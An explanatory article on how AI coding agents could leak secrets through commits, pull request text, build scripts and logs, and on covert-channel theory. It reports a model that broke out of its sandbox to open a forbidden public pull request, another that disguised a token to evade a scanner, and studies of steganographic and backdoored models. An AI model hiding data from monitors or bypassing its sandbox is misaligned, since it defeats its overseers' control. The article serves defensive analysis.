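# Covert data exfiltration through code commits and build artifacts written by AI agents

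## What is a covert exfiltration channel in an agent's code?

Exfiltration is the movement of private data, whether deliberate or accidental, to someone who has no right to it. Usually a program inside a company sends the data to an outside server, and defenders watch or cut that connection. A coding agent is an AI model that reads a code repository, runs tools and writes changes with little or no supervision. Cutting its network connections is not enough to prevent exfiltration, because the company still passes the agent's work on to colleagues, build servers and, in an open-source project, the public.

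A covert channel passes information through something that is not meant to carry it, or that the security policy does not allow to carry it. Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973 for channels not intended to pass information at all. In an agent's code, a covert channel is a part of the ordinary output, such as a filename or a build log, that also contains private data a normal reader would not notice. That part is called the carrier.

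### From task to pull request

In the running example, a company keeps the code of a web application in a public repository, a folder of project files with the history of every change to them. A user reports that the settings page shows "Saved" but the old setting comes back when the page reloads. A developer assigns the bug to a coding agent. The application's tests need a database, so the company has put the database password in the agent's environment variables, named values that any program running in that environment can read. The agent has no internet access, and its job is to deliver a fix that others will read and build.

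The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what its programs can read, change and contact. OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the guide to that company's coding agent, describes a loop in which the software calls the model, carries out the actions in the model's reply (opening a file, editing it, running a tool) and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels. For the settings bug, the agent reproduces the fault, changes the function responsible, adds a test and runs the checks. The output of those tools is added to the model's input. If a failing test prints its database settings, that input now includes the password, even though the agent never searched for it.

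When the fix is ready, the agent records it as a commit, a set of changes with a message and author details. The agent adds the commit to a branch, a separate line of work, and a push copies the branch to the code host. A pull request then proposes merging the branch into the main code, with a description and room for comments. The timing varies by product. GitHub's agent opens a draft pull request at the start and pushes commits to it while it works, according to *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, from GitHub's owner, Microsoft. In cloud sessions, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, pushes when the work is complete.

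An agent without internet access can still push code because a proxy outside the sandbox handles its GitHub operations. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials out of the virtual machine where the agent runs, and the proxy attaches them to each operation as it passes through. "No internet access" therefore means that the agent's programs cannot open connections to arbitrary destinations. The connection to the repository stays open because the company needs it to receive the fix.

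Other machines, called CI (continuous integration) servers, build and test the code after each change, often with network access and their own secrets (credentials such as passwords or access tokens). They follow a build script, a file of commands that turns the source code into a working program. They also download the project's dependencies, the outside software packages that the program declares it needs. Each file this process produces, whether a finished package, a log or a test report, is an artifact. The agent may also keep changing the code during this process. Claude Code, for example, can watch its own pull request and push more commits when a check fails or a reviewer leaves a comment.

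The example combines features of real products. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub exposes the secrets that a company configures for its agent as environment variables. It also restricts the agent's internet access with a firewall that the company can adjust. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs offline by default, but it removes configured secrets before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Anthropic offers network secrets that a session can use without having access to their values. The example would not apply to a company that handled the password in either of these last two ways, but it may well apply to companies whose tests need to log in to a live database.

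### Where the data crosses from private to public

The password is private while it stays inside the sandbox. It becomes public when a commit containing it is pushed to a public repository, whether or not that commit is later merged. Under GitHub's model, commits arrive while the agent is still working, so the password can be exposed before any reviewer opens the pull request. GitHub masks secret values in the agent's session logs, but a log with no visible secrets doesn't show that the commits are free of them. If the repository were private, the push would still expose the password to everyone with read access, a smaller group that shouldn't see it either.

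Data can also leak through the build, even if the commit contains no secret. A build script or test that the agent has changed will run on the CI server, where it may be able to read that server's secrets and use a network connection that the agent never had. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that GitHub does not run automated workflows on the agent's changes until someone with write permission approves them, and that whoever requested the work cannot approve the pull request. These rules protect the CI server's secrets but not the database password, which had already leaked when the agent pushed the commit.

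### Open and concealed leaks

A leak is concealed when data in the agent's output looks like ordinary work to a normal reader, but someone who knows where and how to look can recover it. In an open leak, the data is in the commit as plain text, such as a password in a settings file that the agent added to make its test pass. Anyone who reads the file can see the password, and a program that searches for credentials can find it.

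*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews an experiment called TrojanStego, in which researchers trained models to hide 32-bit secrets in ordinary prose. A receiver who knew the scheme recovered the secrets with 87% accuracy, and with more than 97% when comparing three versions of the text. Human readers found the texts hard to tell from normal ones. The experiment shows that models can hide data this way, but it is little evidence of how often they do, because the secrets were only four bytes long, shorter than almost any password, and the models were trained specifically to hide them.

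"A normal reader would notice" is a weaker standard than it sounds. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from software developer Simon Willison's weblog, describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid developers and, partway through each session, replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Approving a command is a different task from reviewing a pull request, and people may read code more carefully. Still, reviewers can miss an unconcealed leak in a long change because they don't read that far.

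### Accident, prompt injection and the unapproved route

The same password in the same commit can have got there for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which.

An agent can leak data without anyone intending it to. It may copy a password into a test file to make the test pass, or paste a tool's output into the pull request description to prove that a fix works. Some product settings make such accidents more likely than a company might expect. Administrators can tell GitHub's Copilot to ignore certain files, but GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* warns that the cloud agent does not honor those exclusions and can see and update the files. Anthropic's Claude Code takes a precaution earlier, when a developer uploads a local repository to a cloud session. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials or keys, but on native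 Windows it uploads them.

In prompt injection, an outsider places text in material that the agent will read, and the agent treats that text as instructions. The outsider doesn't need access to the company's systems. In the running example, they could put the text in the bug report, since anyone can file one on a public repository.

The remaining cause is an agent that pursues its task in a way nobody approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public benchmark, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened a public pull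 request. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. The material was a research result and contained no credentials, but the episode resembles a leak because the model published its work where OpenAI had forbidden it to, and closing the pull request did not undo the disclosure.

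That case is close to prompt injection because the model followed text it had read over the instruction it had been given, but the benchmark's organizers weren't trying to get anything from OpenAI. Concealment doesn't necessarily indicate an outside attack either. In another episode, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the same OpenAI model, which then disguised the token to get past the scanner. The model stated this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so the user could see what was happening even though the scanner could not.

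Matsuoka warns that different causes can leave the same record of tool use and the same lost data but require different evidence and different repairs. One cause he distinguishes is a model trained to leak data in response to a hidden signal, which an outsider or supplier could arrange in advance. Researchers have built such models in the laboratory, using invented user data. In the running example, this would count as sabotage of the agent itself, and cleaning up the bug report would not fix it.

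### The lethal trifecta

The best-known account of when prompt injection leads to data theft is Willison's post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 16, 2025). It describes three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Willison argues that an attacker can easily get an agent with all three to fetch private data and send it out. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request, the web page and the bug report as one sequence of tokens (units of text), and it cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

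The third capability covers any way of getting information back to the attacker, so it includes commits as well as network connections. Willison's list includes a link that a user might click and a GitHub case from the weeks before the post. In that case, a single connector between AI models and GitHub could read public issues, which an attacker might have written, reach private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had found there. In the running example, the password, the bug report and the pull request are the same three parts, and all of them remained after the internet was switched off.

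Willison recommends removing one of the three, and generally finds outward communication the easiest to remove. This works for a chat assistant, which is still useful if it can't load web addresses an attacker chooses, but it works less well for a coding agent, whose job is to deliver code. Withholding the password is often more practical, as OpenAI does by deleting configured secrets before the agent starts.

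Better resistance to the injected text would also help, and there is evidence of it. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test three of its 2026 models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether each action may go ahead. All 720 injection attempts, across 72 scenarios, failed. Willison, who wrote about the result in August 2026, wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the mode could stop a malicious outside package that the project's own instructions tell the agent to run. Even if the attempts are treated as independent, zero successes in 720 is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and an attacker can try many times.

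The trifecta describes theft by an outsider, so it understates other risks, such as an accidental leak, which needs only the private data and the way out. Matsuoka lists five conditions for a malicious leak: access to a secret, a trigger, authority to act, a permitted way out, and an adversary able to receive or decode the result. The theft fails if any one is missing. Open and concealed leaks differ in the last condition, because a concealed password is useful only to someone who can recover it, while anyone who finds a plain one in a public repository can use it.

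### Exfiltration to a code repository in MITRE ATT&CK

Security teams had a name for part of this before coding agents existed. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the techniques that attackers use, lists "Exfiltration to Code Repository" (T1567.001) under *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (T1567, 2020). The definition covers adversaries who send stolen data to a code repository rather than over their main command and control channel, the connection through which they direct the machines they have broken into. According to the entry, this works well because traffic to a code host's programming interface is usually encrypted. A popular host also gives cover, since machines on the victim's network already connect to it. The parent entry adds that firewall rules may already permit such traffic.

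A recent case in the catalog is Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading malicious program that came to light in September 2025. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Shai-Hulud* (2026), it created a repository under the victim's account, committed the victim's secrets to it, and switched private repositories to public. In the running example, the data would leave through the company's usual repository rather than a new one, in a pull request that the company had asked for.

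This weakens the defenses that MITRE proposes. One is a web proxy that blocks unauthorized services, but here the code host is authorized. For detection, MITRE suggests looking for programs that read sensitive files and then upload to a code host, and for pushes outside working hours. But a coding agent reads files and pushes commits as part of its normal work, and it can be scheduled to run at night. The definition of T1567.001 also assumes an adversary, so it does not cover an agent that commits the database password by mistake, even though this exposes the password just as fully.

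## What can still carry data out once the network is cut off?

A network block stops a program in the sandbox from sending data directly to an outsider's server. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a developer asks Codex to fix an issue whose text contains hidden instructions to run a script. The script sends the latest commit message to an outside address. With internet access off, the agent may still follow the instructions, but the connection fails and the message stays in the sandbox. The block doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so it works against both injected text and the model's own mistakes.

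A sandbox does not completely isolate a coding agent, because the agent's finished work still leaves by a route other than the network. Anthropic's current documentation describes Claude Code's sandbox as reducing risk and warns that it is not a complete isolation boundary. Companies have sometimes claimed more. In *Beyond permission prompts*, a post about the same sandbox, Anthropic wrote that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful prompt injection.

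### Network defaults of the main coding agents

"Offline" means different things in different products, mainly because many projects won't build until a package manager has downloaded their dependencies. In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, a setup script installs packages with full internet access before the agent starts working offline. Anthropic and GitHub leave their cloud agents online but restrict them to an allowlist of approved addresses, which by default includes the main public registries that package managers download from.

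OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub document these defaults:

| Agent | Network access by default |
|---|---|
| Codex, cloud | On during setup, off while the agent works |
| Codex, on the user's machine | Off; a command that needs the network requires approval |
| Claude Code, cloud | An allowlist of about 130 entries, including package registries, code hosts and cloud platforms |
| Claude Code, on the user's machine | No sandbox; once the user turns it on, the list of allowed sites starts empty |
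| Copilot cloud agent | A firewall that allows package registries, container registries and a few other download sites, plus the GitHub hosts the agent needs |
| Copilot app, on the user's machine | No sandbox until the user turns it on |

Codex is the only one of the three that restricts the network by default on a developer's own machine. Copilot's local sandbox only became generally available in October (GitHub, 2026). If a sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without one unless someone has changed a setting, whereas in the Copilot app the command fails with an error, according to a September announcement from GitHub (2026). A company that relies on local sandboxes should therefore make them compulsory, which administrators can do in both Claude Code and Copilot.

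An allowlist protects data only if outsiders can't receive it at the approved addresses. Claude Code's default cloud list includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, as well as wildcard entries for large cloud platforms that host many unrelated customers. OpenAI's optional preset for Codex, which has about 70 domains, includes the same three code hosts. Anthropic warns in its guide to the local sandbox that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can open a path for exfiltration. The sandbox's proxy approves connections by hostname and, by default, doesn't examine their encrypted contents.

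Administrators can tighten the lists of allowed sites. GitHub lets them limit an entry to one part of a site, such as the packages of a single project. OpenAI lets them restrict the agent to the types of web request normally used to fetch information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the server still receives every address the agent requests. For companies that need stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Cutting off the network entirely is the strictest option, but package installs then fail unless the company has supplied the packages in advance.

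### Connections outside the block

Even a strict network setting may cover only part of the agent. Copilot's firewall applies to programs that the cloud agent starts through its command-line tool, but not to the configured setup steps or to MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which connect a model to outside tools and data. GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may get past the firewall. Claude Code's local sandbox covers shell commands, while its built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules.

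Anthropic's cloud sessions have a similar gap by design. Connectors can reach outside services that aren't on the user's allowlist, because the traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. If a company restricts the network but leaves its chat connector on, the agent may still be able to post messages there. Anthropic advises users to turn off connectors they don't need.

The agent also needs a connection to its model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. Those servers receive the contents of the files that the agent reads. GitHub treats this separately from sandboxing, and applies its local sandbox rules to the agent's tools regardless of the model. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on GitHub's CI service, proxies outside the agent's container hold sensitive credentials such as access tokens, according to InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern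 CI CD Systems*. That protects the tokens, but the model provider still receives the text. This may be exfiltration if the agent reads a file that the company meant to withhold, but not if the company has agreed to share the text.

The proxy that handles Claude Code's GitHub operations allows less than a general internet connection would. It accepts API requests only for the repositories attached to the session, and it blocks deleting branches and pushing tags (labels for particular versions). It doesn't restrict which branches a push can update, so a company that wants that limit must set it on GitHub. These controls restrict where the agent can send work and which operations it can perform, but they don't check the content, so the agent could still push a commit that contains a password.

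### Shared services inside the company

Some companies keep agents off public package registries by running an internal service that downloads approved packages and passes them on. Users may also be able to write to such a service, even if it appears only to supply software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that agents without internet access used a shared internal package service to leave messages for one another.

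Any shared service that agents can write to, such as a build cache, an issue tracker or a shared drive, is a possible channel. An agent with no internet access can use it to pass private data to an agent with wider access. A network log at the company's outer boundary wouldn't show that transfer.

The obvious remedy is to let agents download from the service but not write to it. If agents must write to it, the company can give each task its own copy and delete that copy afterward. Anthropic's cloud environments partly do this. Every session starts in a fresh virtual machine. Sessions may share a saved copy of the files that the setup script installed, but packages that the agent installs later do not carry over to other sessions. The repository remains a possible route, because it exists so that several people and programs can write to it and read from it.

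### Output that is read and output that acts

GitHub's *Security Architecture* plans for an attacker who has taken over a container and can make it do anything its privileges allow. A summary of the design by the blog htekdev lists pull request descriptions, issues and comments as places where a compromised agent could put secrets. Because these are ordinary features of the site, GitHub holds the agent's proposed changes for analysis before publishing them.

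An agent's output can carry private data out of the sandbox in two ways. It can contain the data when it leaves, as a comment, filename or screenshot might, so that anyone who can see and understand it can read the data. It can also cause a computer to do something after release, as a build script does when the CI server runs it.

In the settings-page example, the agent copies the database password into a test file, where anyone who reads the file can see it. The agent could instead change the test to print all of the machine's settings when it fails. The commit would then contain no password, but when the test failed on the CI server, the log would show any secrets in that server's settings.

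| Carrier | Who reads or runs it | Who can see the result | Published case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read after release** | | | |
| Source text, comments, file and directory names | Reviewers, other developers and search tools | Anyone who can read the repository | Shai-Hulud committed victims' secrets to repositories |
| Commit messages and pull request text | Reviewers and people who receive notifications | Anyone who can read the repository, plus those recipients | The GitHub connector case that Willison described |
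| Images | People who open the file or the pull request | Anyone with access to either | Screenshots that coding agents published |
| Build logs and test reports | Developers investigating a build | Anyone who can open the build's records | The tj-actions attack (2025), which put CI secrets in build logs |
| **Acts after release** | | | |
| Dependency declarations | Package managers on developers' machines and CI servers | The registry sees the request; a malicious package can pass data to its publisher | Dependency confusion (2021), in which package managers fetched outsiders' packages in place of internal ones |
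| Links and remote images | A reader's browser, or the service that displays the page | The owner of the server at that address | CamoLeak (2025), a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat |
| Build scripts, tests and CI settings | CI servers, often with network access and secrets | Whoever receives the connection or can read the log | The Codecov attack (2021), in which an altered script sent out CI secrets |

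Most of these cases did not involve a coding agent. People carried out the Codecov and tj-actions attacks, and a security researcher demonstrated dependency confusion. The cases are still good evidence of what can carry data out, because a CI server runs a script the same way regardless of who wrote it, but they don't show how often an agent would write such a script.

### Who can see output that is read

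Anyone who can read the repository can read most output of this kind, and even a private repository may be open to hundreds of employees and contractors. People can see filenames without opening the files, because the names also appear in lists of changes, error messages and build logs. Deleting a file in a later commit doesn't remove it from the history, and anyone who has already copied the repository keeps the earlier version.

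Commit messages and pull request descriptions get less attention than code, partly because software writes some of them. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, it puts a link to the session transcript in each commit and in the pull request, unless the user turns this off. After a leak, an authorized reviewer can use the link to look up what the agent read and ran. The transcript may contain private tool output, so the company needs to control who can open it.

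Images are also hard to check. An agent that has fixed a settings page might attach a screenshot to prove that the new setting survives a reload. If the agent used a real account, the screenshot may also show a customer's name and email address. A reviewer checking the setting may overlook them, and a scanner that searches text files won't find them.

Unlike the other channels, logs usually don't exist yet when a reviewer examines the commit. The CI server writes them later from whatever the tests and build tools print. Checking the agent's files before release therefore can't by itself keep private data out of the logs, so the company also has to limit which secrets the CI server holds and who can open the logs.

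### What output can do on another machine

If an agent's output is executable, it runs with the permissions of the machine that receives it, and the agent's sandbox no longer applies. For example, most database drivers, the components that connect programs to a database, can't connect from inside Claude Code's local sandbox. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests running the script that needs the database outside the sandbox, with the user approving each run. It warns that the script then has the user's full access, and that Claude can edit the script if it is in the project folder. The user therefore has to check the script's contents before each approval, because they may have changed even if the file name hasn't.

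The local sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code prevents commands from changing shell startup files, certain editor settings, the agent's own configuration, and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. A command that could edit those files might give itself more permissions or arrange for code to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's Codex makes its own configuration folder read-only, along with the whole folder where Git stores a project's history, so sandboxed commands can't record commits in that project, as they can in Claude Code.

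Neither list covers a project's ordinary build scripts, tests or dependency declarations. Adding them would be hard because fixing software often means changing those files. Codex has an optional automatic reviewer that checks for data exfiltration, but it looks only at actions that already need approval, such as a blocked network request. An edit to a build script inside the project folder needs no approval, so the reviewer doesn't check it.

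A single line declaring a dependency can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody at the company has read. Many package managers also let a package run code during installation. A reviewer who approves the line is in effect trusting the package's publisher, so the review needs to happen before a machine with secrets or internet access installs the package.

Links and remote images belong partly to both classes. The agent must first write the private data into the address, so a check of the text could in principle find it. A reader's browser then sends the address to the outside server, either when the reader clicks the link or, for an image, when the page loads. The recipient therefore needs no access to the repository, so making it private doesn't solve the problem. GitHub fixed CamoLeak by turning off images in Copilot Chat, which removed the automatic request.

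The same file can also change class depending on who or what uses it, so sorting files by type will miss some of the risk. For example, a reviewer reads a test, while a CI server runs it. A compiler ignores comments, but another coding agent may read one and treat it as an instruction.

A company can check output that will only be read for private data before the work leaves. If the output includes a build script, the company also has to consider what the script will do on a different machine, where it can use information that isn't in the commit. Testing the agent's branch on a CI server with no secrets and no more network access than the agent had can reduce the possible damage.

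## Can hidden communication in ordinary output be ruled out?

A check on an agent's commits finds only the private data it can recognize. A company can rule out a leak if the agent never had access to the data. If the agent did have access, covert channel theory offers ways to limit how much leaks, but no practical way to prove that nothing did. Researchers developed much of this theory between the 1970s and the early 1990s, for computers that many users shared.

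### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. The operating system can stop the service from reading files the customer hasn't shared, but the service can still send its owner the data the customer gave it. Lampson observed that a customer who gets wrong results can at least show them as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. In the running example, the company is the customer, the coding agent is the service, and the database password is the confidential data. Anyone who reads the public repository could be the receiver.

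Lampson listed possible leaks, starting with the obvious ones. The service could store the data and return it when its owner next used the service, write the data to a file that the owner could read, or send the owner a message. It could also encode data in its bill, since the owner must get a copy. In the least obvious leak, the service could vary how heavily it used the computer, and another program could observe the changes in performance. This signal would be noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code could make it reliable as long as the effect wasn't zero.

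He sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places maintained by the operating system where the service can write and an outside program can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels, in his original narrow sense, are side effects such as the change in the machine's workload.

A commit that leaks data is a covert channel only in the broader sense of a channel that breaks the security policy. In Lampson's terms, it is a legitimate channel, like the bill a service sends its customer.

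Lampson then looked for rules that would confine any program, including a hostile one. The program must not retain information from one use to the next. If it also never calls another program, it can't leak, but Lampson rejected total isolation as impractical because even routine work depends on the operating system. His next rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call others as long as each is either trusted or also confined. The operating system can't be confined, so it has to be trusted, and its designers must find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. According to Millen (1987), one reason channels survive strict access control is that information can be obtained from more than a computer's protected files. Even an error message that denies access can reveal something.

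Lampson proposed masking legitimate and covert channels, which means that the customer determines everything the program puts into them. The operating system enforces the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Customers would even write their own bills, which Lampson compared to filling out a purchase order. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the job.

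Masking works for a bill because the bill has one correct total, which the customer can calculate independently. A bug fix has many correct versions, so a company would have to write the fix itself to specify every character of the commit, and it would then have no need for the agent. Lampson also mentioned a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting the capacity of the covert channels. The US Defense Department later adopted this approach.

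### Storage channels, timing channels and acceptable rates

In 1985, the US Department of Defense issued criteria for evaluating secure computers. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, distinguishes two types of covert channel. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of the system to change the response time that another observes. By analogy, the contents of an agent's commit are a storage channel, and its arrival time could be a timing channel.

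The National Computer Security Center, a US government body, followed the criteria with a longer manual, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. Its main author, Gligor (1993), wrote that there is no fundamental theoretical distinction between storage and timing channels, but he kept both terms for consistency with the criteria. Developers had to search for storage channels to qualify for class B2, and for timing channels as well to qualify for the next class up, B3.

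The criteria set thresholds by bandwidth, the number of bits a channel can carry each second, and don't require developers to eliminate every channel. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The final column below shows how long a channel at each rate would take to leak a 64-bit encryption key.

| Bits per second | Official guidance | Time to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above this, the rate is "high" and inappropriate in a secure system | Under 1 second |
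| 1 | Below this, acceptable in most settings | About 1 minute |
| 0.1 | Above this, the system should be able to audit the channel's use where possible | Under 11 minutes |
| 0.002 | Gligor's suggested limit for keys that last eight hours | About 9 hours |

The 100-bit threshold came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The guideline's reasoning was that a computer can hardly be called secure if it can leak information as fast as a common device normally displays it. The guideline tolerated slower channels because removing them could slow the whole computer for its legitimate users.

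Gligor acknowledged that no specific policy justified the two lower thresholds, and he used two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data. In the first, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of farm crops. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image, so an hour's use would expose less than 0.2% of the collection, and auditors would probably notice. He considered that threat negligible. In the second, a channel 100,000 times slower would expose the entire 64-bit key early in its eight-hour life. The database password is much more like the key than the images because it is short and valuable.

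Gligor described three ways to deal with a known channel. Designers can eliminate it, for example by giving each security level its own share of memory. They can slow it down by adding noise or delays, which often reduces system performance. One method, which randomized the timing information available to programs, slowed a computer by 5% to 6%. Or they can leave the channel in place and audit its use, which may deter people from using it. But auditors generally can't recover what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it, and they often can't tell real data from noise. Similarly, a complete record of an agent's commits shows what the agent published, but not whether the agent's choices contained a message.

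Gligor also argued that covert channels are irrelevant where the policy lets users, and programs acting for them, release the users' data. Under such a policy, a hostile program can send the data out through an ordinary request and doesn't need to hide it. For a company with a coding agent, hidden channels therefore become the main concern only after it has dealt with open leaks. If nothing stops the agent from committing a password in plain text, limits on hidden channels add little protection.

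### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described a different version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden will deliver their messages only if he can read them and they appear innocent. The prisoners must hide the plan inside messages they know the warden will read. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. An agent might be able to hide data in its commits in the same way, even if its employer reads every one.

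Simmons studied message authentication, which adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, he restated his 1983 result. If a message has *r* authentication bits, the sender can use a smaller number, *l*, for a hidden message, which leaves *r* − *l* bits of protection against forgery. The open message doesn't change. With 20 authentication bits, a forger who guesses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the sender uses eight of those bits for a hidden message, the forger succeeds about once in 4,096 attempts. Simmons showed that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

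Researchers distinguish between passive and active wardens. A passive warden reads each message and decides whether to deliver it. An active warden also changes messages to try to destroy hidden content without finding it first. Simmons's own warden went further and was willing to forge messages to trick a prisoner.

Postal censors in the United States were active wardens during the Second World War. In a well-known story, a censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. The change had destroyed a signal that depended on the exact word, and the question gave the correspondents away.

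A code reviewer who can only approve or reject a commit is a passive warden, and so is a scanner that blocks suspicious files. A program that rewrites the agent's code before release is an active warden. Rewriting can remove a message without anyone detecting it first, which helps when the message is well hidden. However, the rewritten code must still work as intended, so information encoded in what the code does, rather than in how it is written, can survive.

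### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a formal definition of one group of users having no effect on what another group sees. Their model is a state machine: users give commands, each command may change the state of the system, and the state determines the output that each user sees. Let *G* and *H* be two groups of users, and let *w* be any sequence of commands, each labeled with the user who gave it. Write *p*(*w*) for the same sequence after deleting every command from a member of *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with *H* if

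output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *p*(*w*)

for every possible sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*. In other words, the members of *H* always see exactly what they would have seen if the members of *G* had done nothing. According to SRI, the research institute where the two worked, the idea has been quite successful as a formal basis for military security policies that separate users by clearance.

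For a secret, it is easier to use an equivalent idea about inputs. Imagine running the agent twice on the same bug with different passwords and everything else unchanged. Under noninterference, an outsider could learn nothing about which password it had. A language model's output usually involves some randomness, so the comparison has to be between probabilities:

P(output = *o*, given password *s*) = P(output = *o*, given password *t*)

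for every possible output *o* and every pair of passwords *s* and *t*.

If the company withholds the password, this equation holds because the agent's work can't depend on something that had no effect on the agent. Nobody needs to inspect the commit or trust the model, and a more capable model can't get around it. But the company has to make sure that nothing else the agent can reach depends on the password. An old copy in the repository's history or a log left behind by a setup script would break the guarantee.

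If the agent had the password, it is very hard to prove that its output doesn't depend on the password. Testing a few passwords may reveal a difference, but it can't show that none exists, because there are too many possible passwords and outputs to try. Even with the same password, two runs may produce different commits. A proof would have to cover the model's own computation as well as the software around it, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding such questions for every program.

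Even an honest agent can violate the strict definition. If the password is wrong, the tests can't reach the database, so the agent sees errors and may write a different fix. The commit then reveals something about whether the password worked, although nobody would call this theft. A fairer test would change the password in the database along with the agent's copy, so that every run could log in. The definition has to allow such legitimate effects without allowing the leak.

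Goguen and Meseguer's framework can express policies with exceptions, such as one that lets two groups communicate only through specified commands. A coding agent's sandbox is meant to enforce a similar policy, with pushed commits as the permitted route, but such a policy doesn't restrict what the commits contain. Goguen and Meseguer also excluded cases in which someone works out unauthorized information from authorized information. A proof that the agent can communicate only through its commits would therefore not establish what a reader could learn from them.

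### How much information a free choice can carry

A company that can't show noninterference can still try to limit how much could leak. Suppose the agent has to choose one of *N* options, all equally acceptable to the company. Someone who sees only the choice can distinguish at most *N* cases. A *k*-bit message requires 2^*k* distinct cases, so the choice can carry at most log₂ *N* bits. For example, a choice among eight options can carry up to three bits. If only one option is acceptable, the choice carries nothing, which is what Lampson's masking achieves.

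The limits on how much information independent choices can carry add up, because the numbers of options multiply. Suppose the secret is an access token of 40 symbols, each drawn at random from an alphabet of 64. There are 64^40 = 2^240 possible tokens, so the token holds 240 bits. There are also 2^240 ways to make 240 independent choices between two options, so in principle those choices could encode the whole token.

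This is an upper limit. Real choices often depend on one another, an unusual combination might attract a reviewer's attention, and the receiver must know how to interpret the choices. These constraints can reduce the amount of data that gets through, but a company would need to know by how much before it could rely on them.

Many secrets contain less information than a random access token. If an attacker knows that someone picked a password from a list of a million common ones, fewer than 20 bits are enough to identify it. Revealing whether a company is about to be sold takes one bit at most. A limit on hidden communication that protects an access token might therefore fail to protect a business secret.

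The 1985 thresholds don't suit this kind of output well. Suppose an agent works for an hour and then publishes a single commit containing a 240-bit token. Its average rate is about 0.07 bits per second, below the level at which the criteria recommend the ability to audit, but it has leaked the whole token. A more useful limit for a coding agent is the total number of bits it could release while the secret is valid. Companies can reduce that total by replacing credentials often, or by reducing the agent's free choices, for instance by rewriting its code into a standard form.

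### Undetectable messages and the unknown normal

The capacity limit applies whether or not anyone notices the message. The cryptographer Christian Cachin defined how hard a hidden message is for a passive warden to detect. His definition compares the probability distribution of normal output, *P*, with the distribution of output that contains hidden messages, *Q*. The measure is their relative entropy:

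D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

The sum covers every output *x* that can normally occur. A smaller sum means the warden has less evidence, and the sum is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The hiding is then perfectly secure, meaning that no test of the output alone can do better than guessing.

For example, suppose a normal writer chooses between two equally good phrases half the time each, while a writer hiding a message chooses the first 60% of the time. The relative entropy is about 0.03 bits per choice, so the warden learns almost nothing from one choice. If the choices are independent, the evidence adds up to about 3 bits over 100 of them, which may be enough to raise suspicion. A warden who sees years of output therefore has a better chance of detecting the message than one who sees a single commit, unless the two distributions match exactly.

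Other cryptographers relaxed the definition to require only that no efficient program can tell the two kinds of output apart. They proved that secure hidden communication is possible under this standard if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. A passive warden therefore can't expect a better detector to solve the problem in general, although it may catch particular schemes that are poorly designed.

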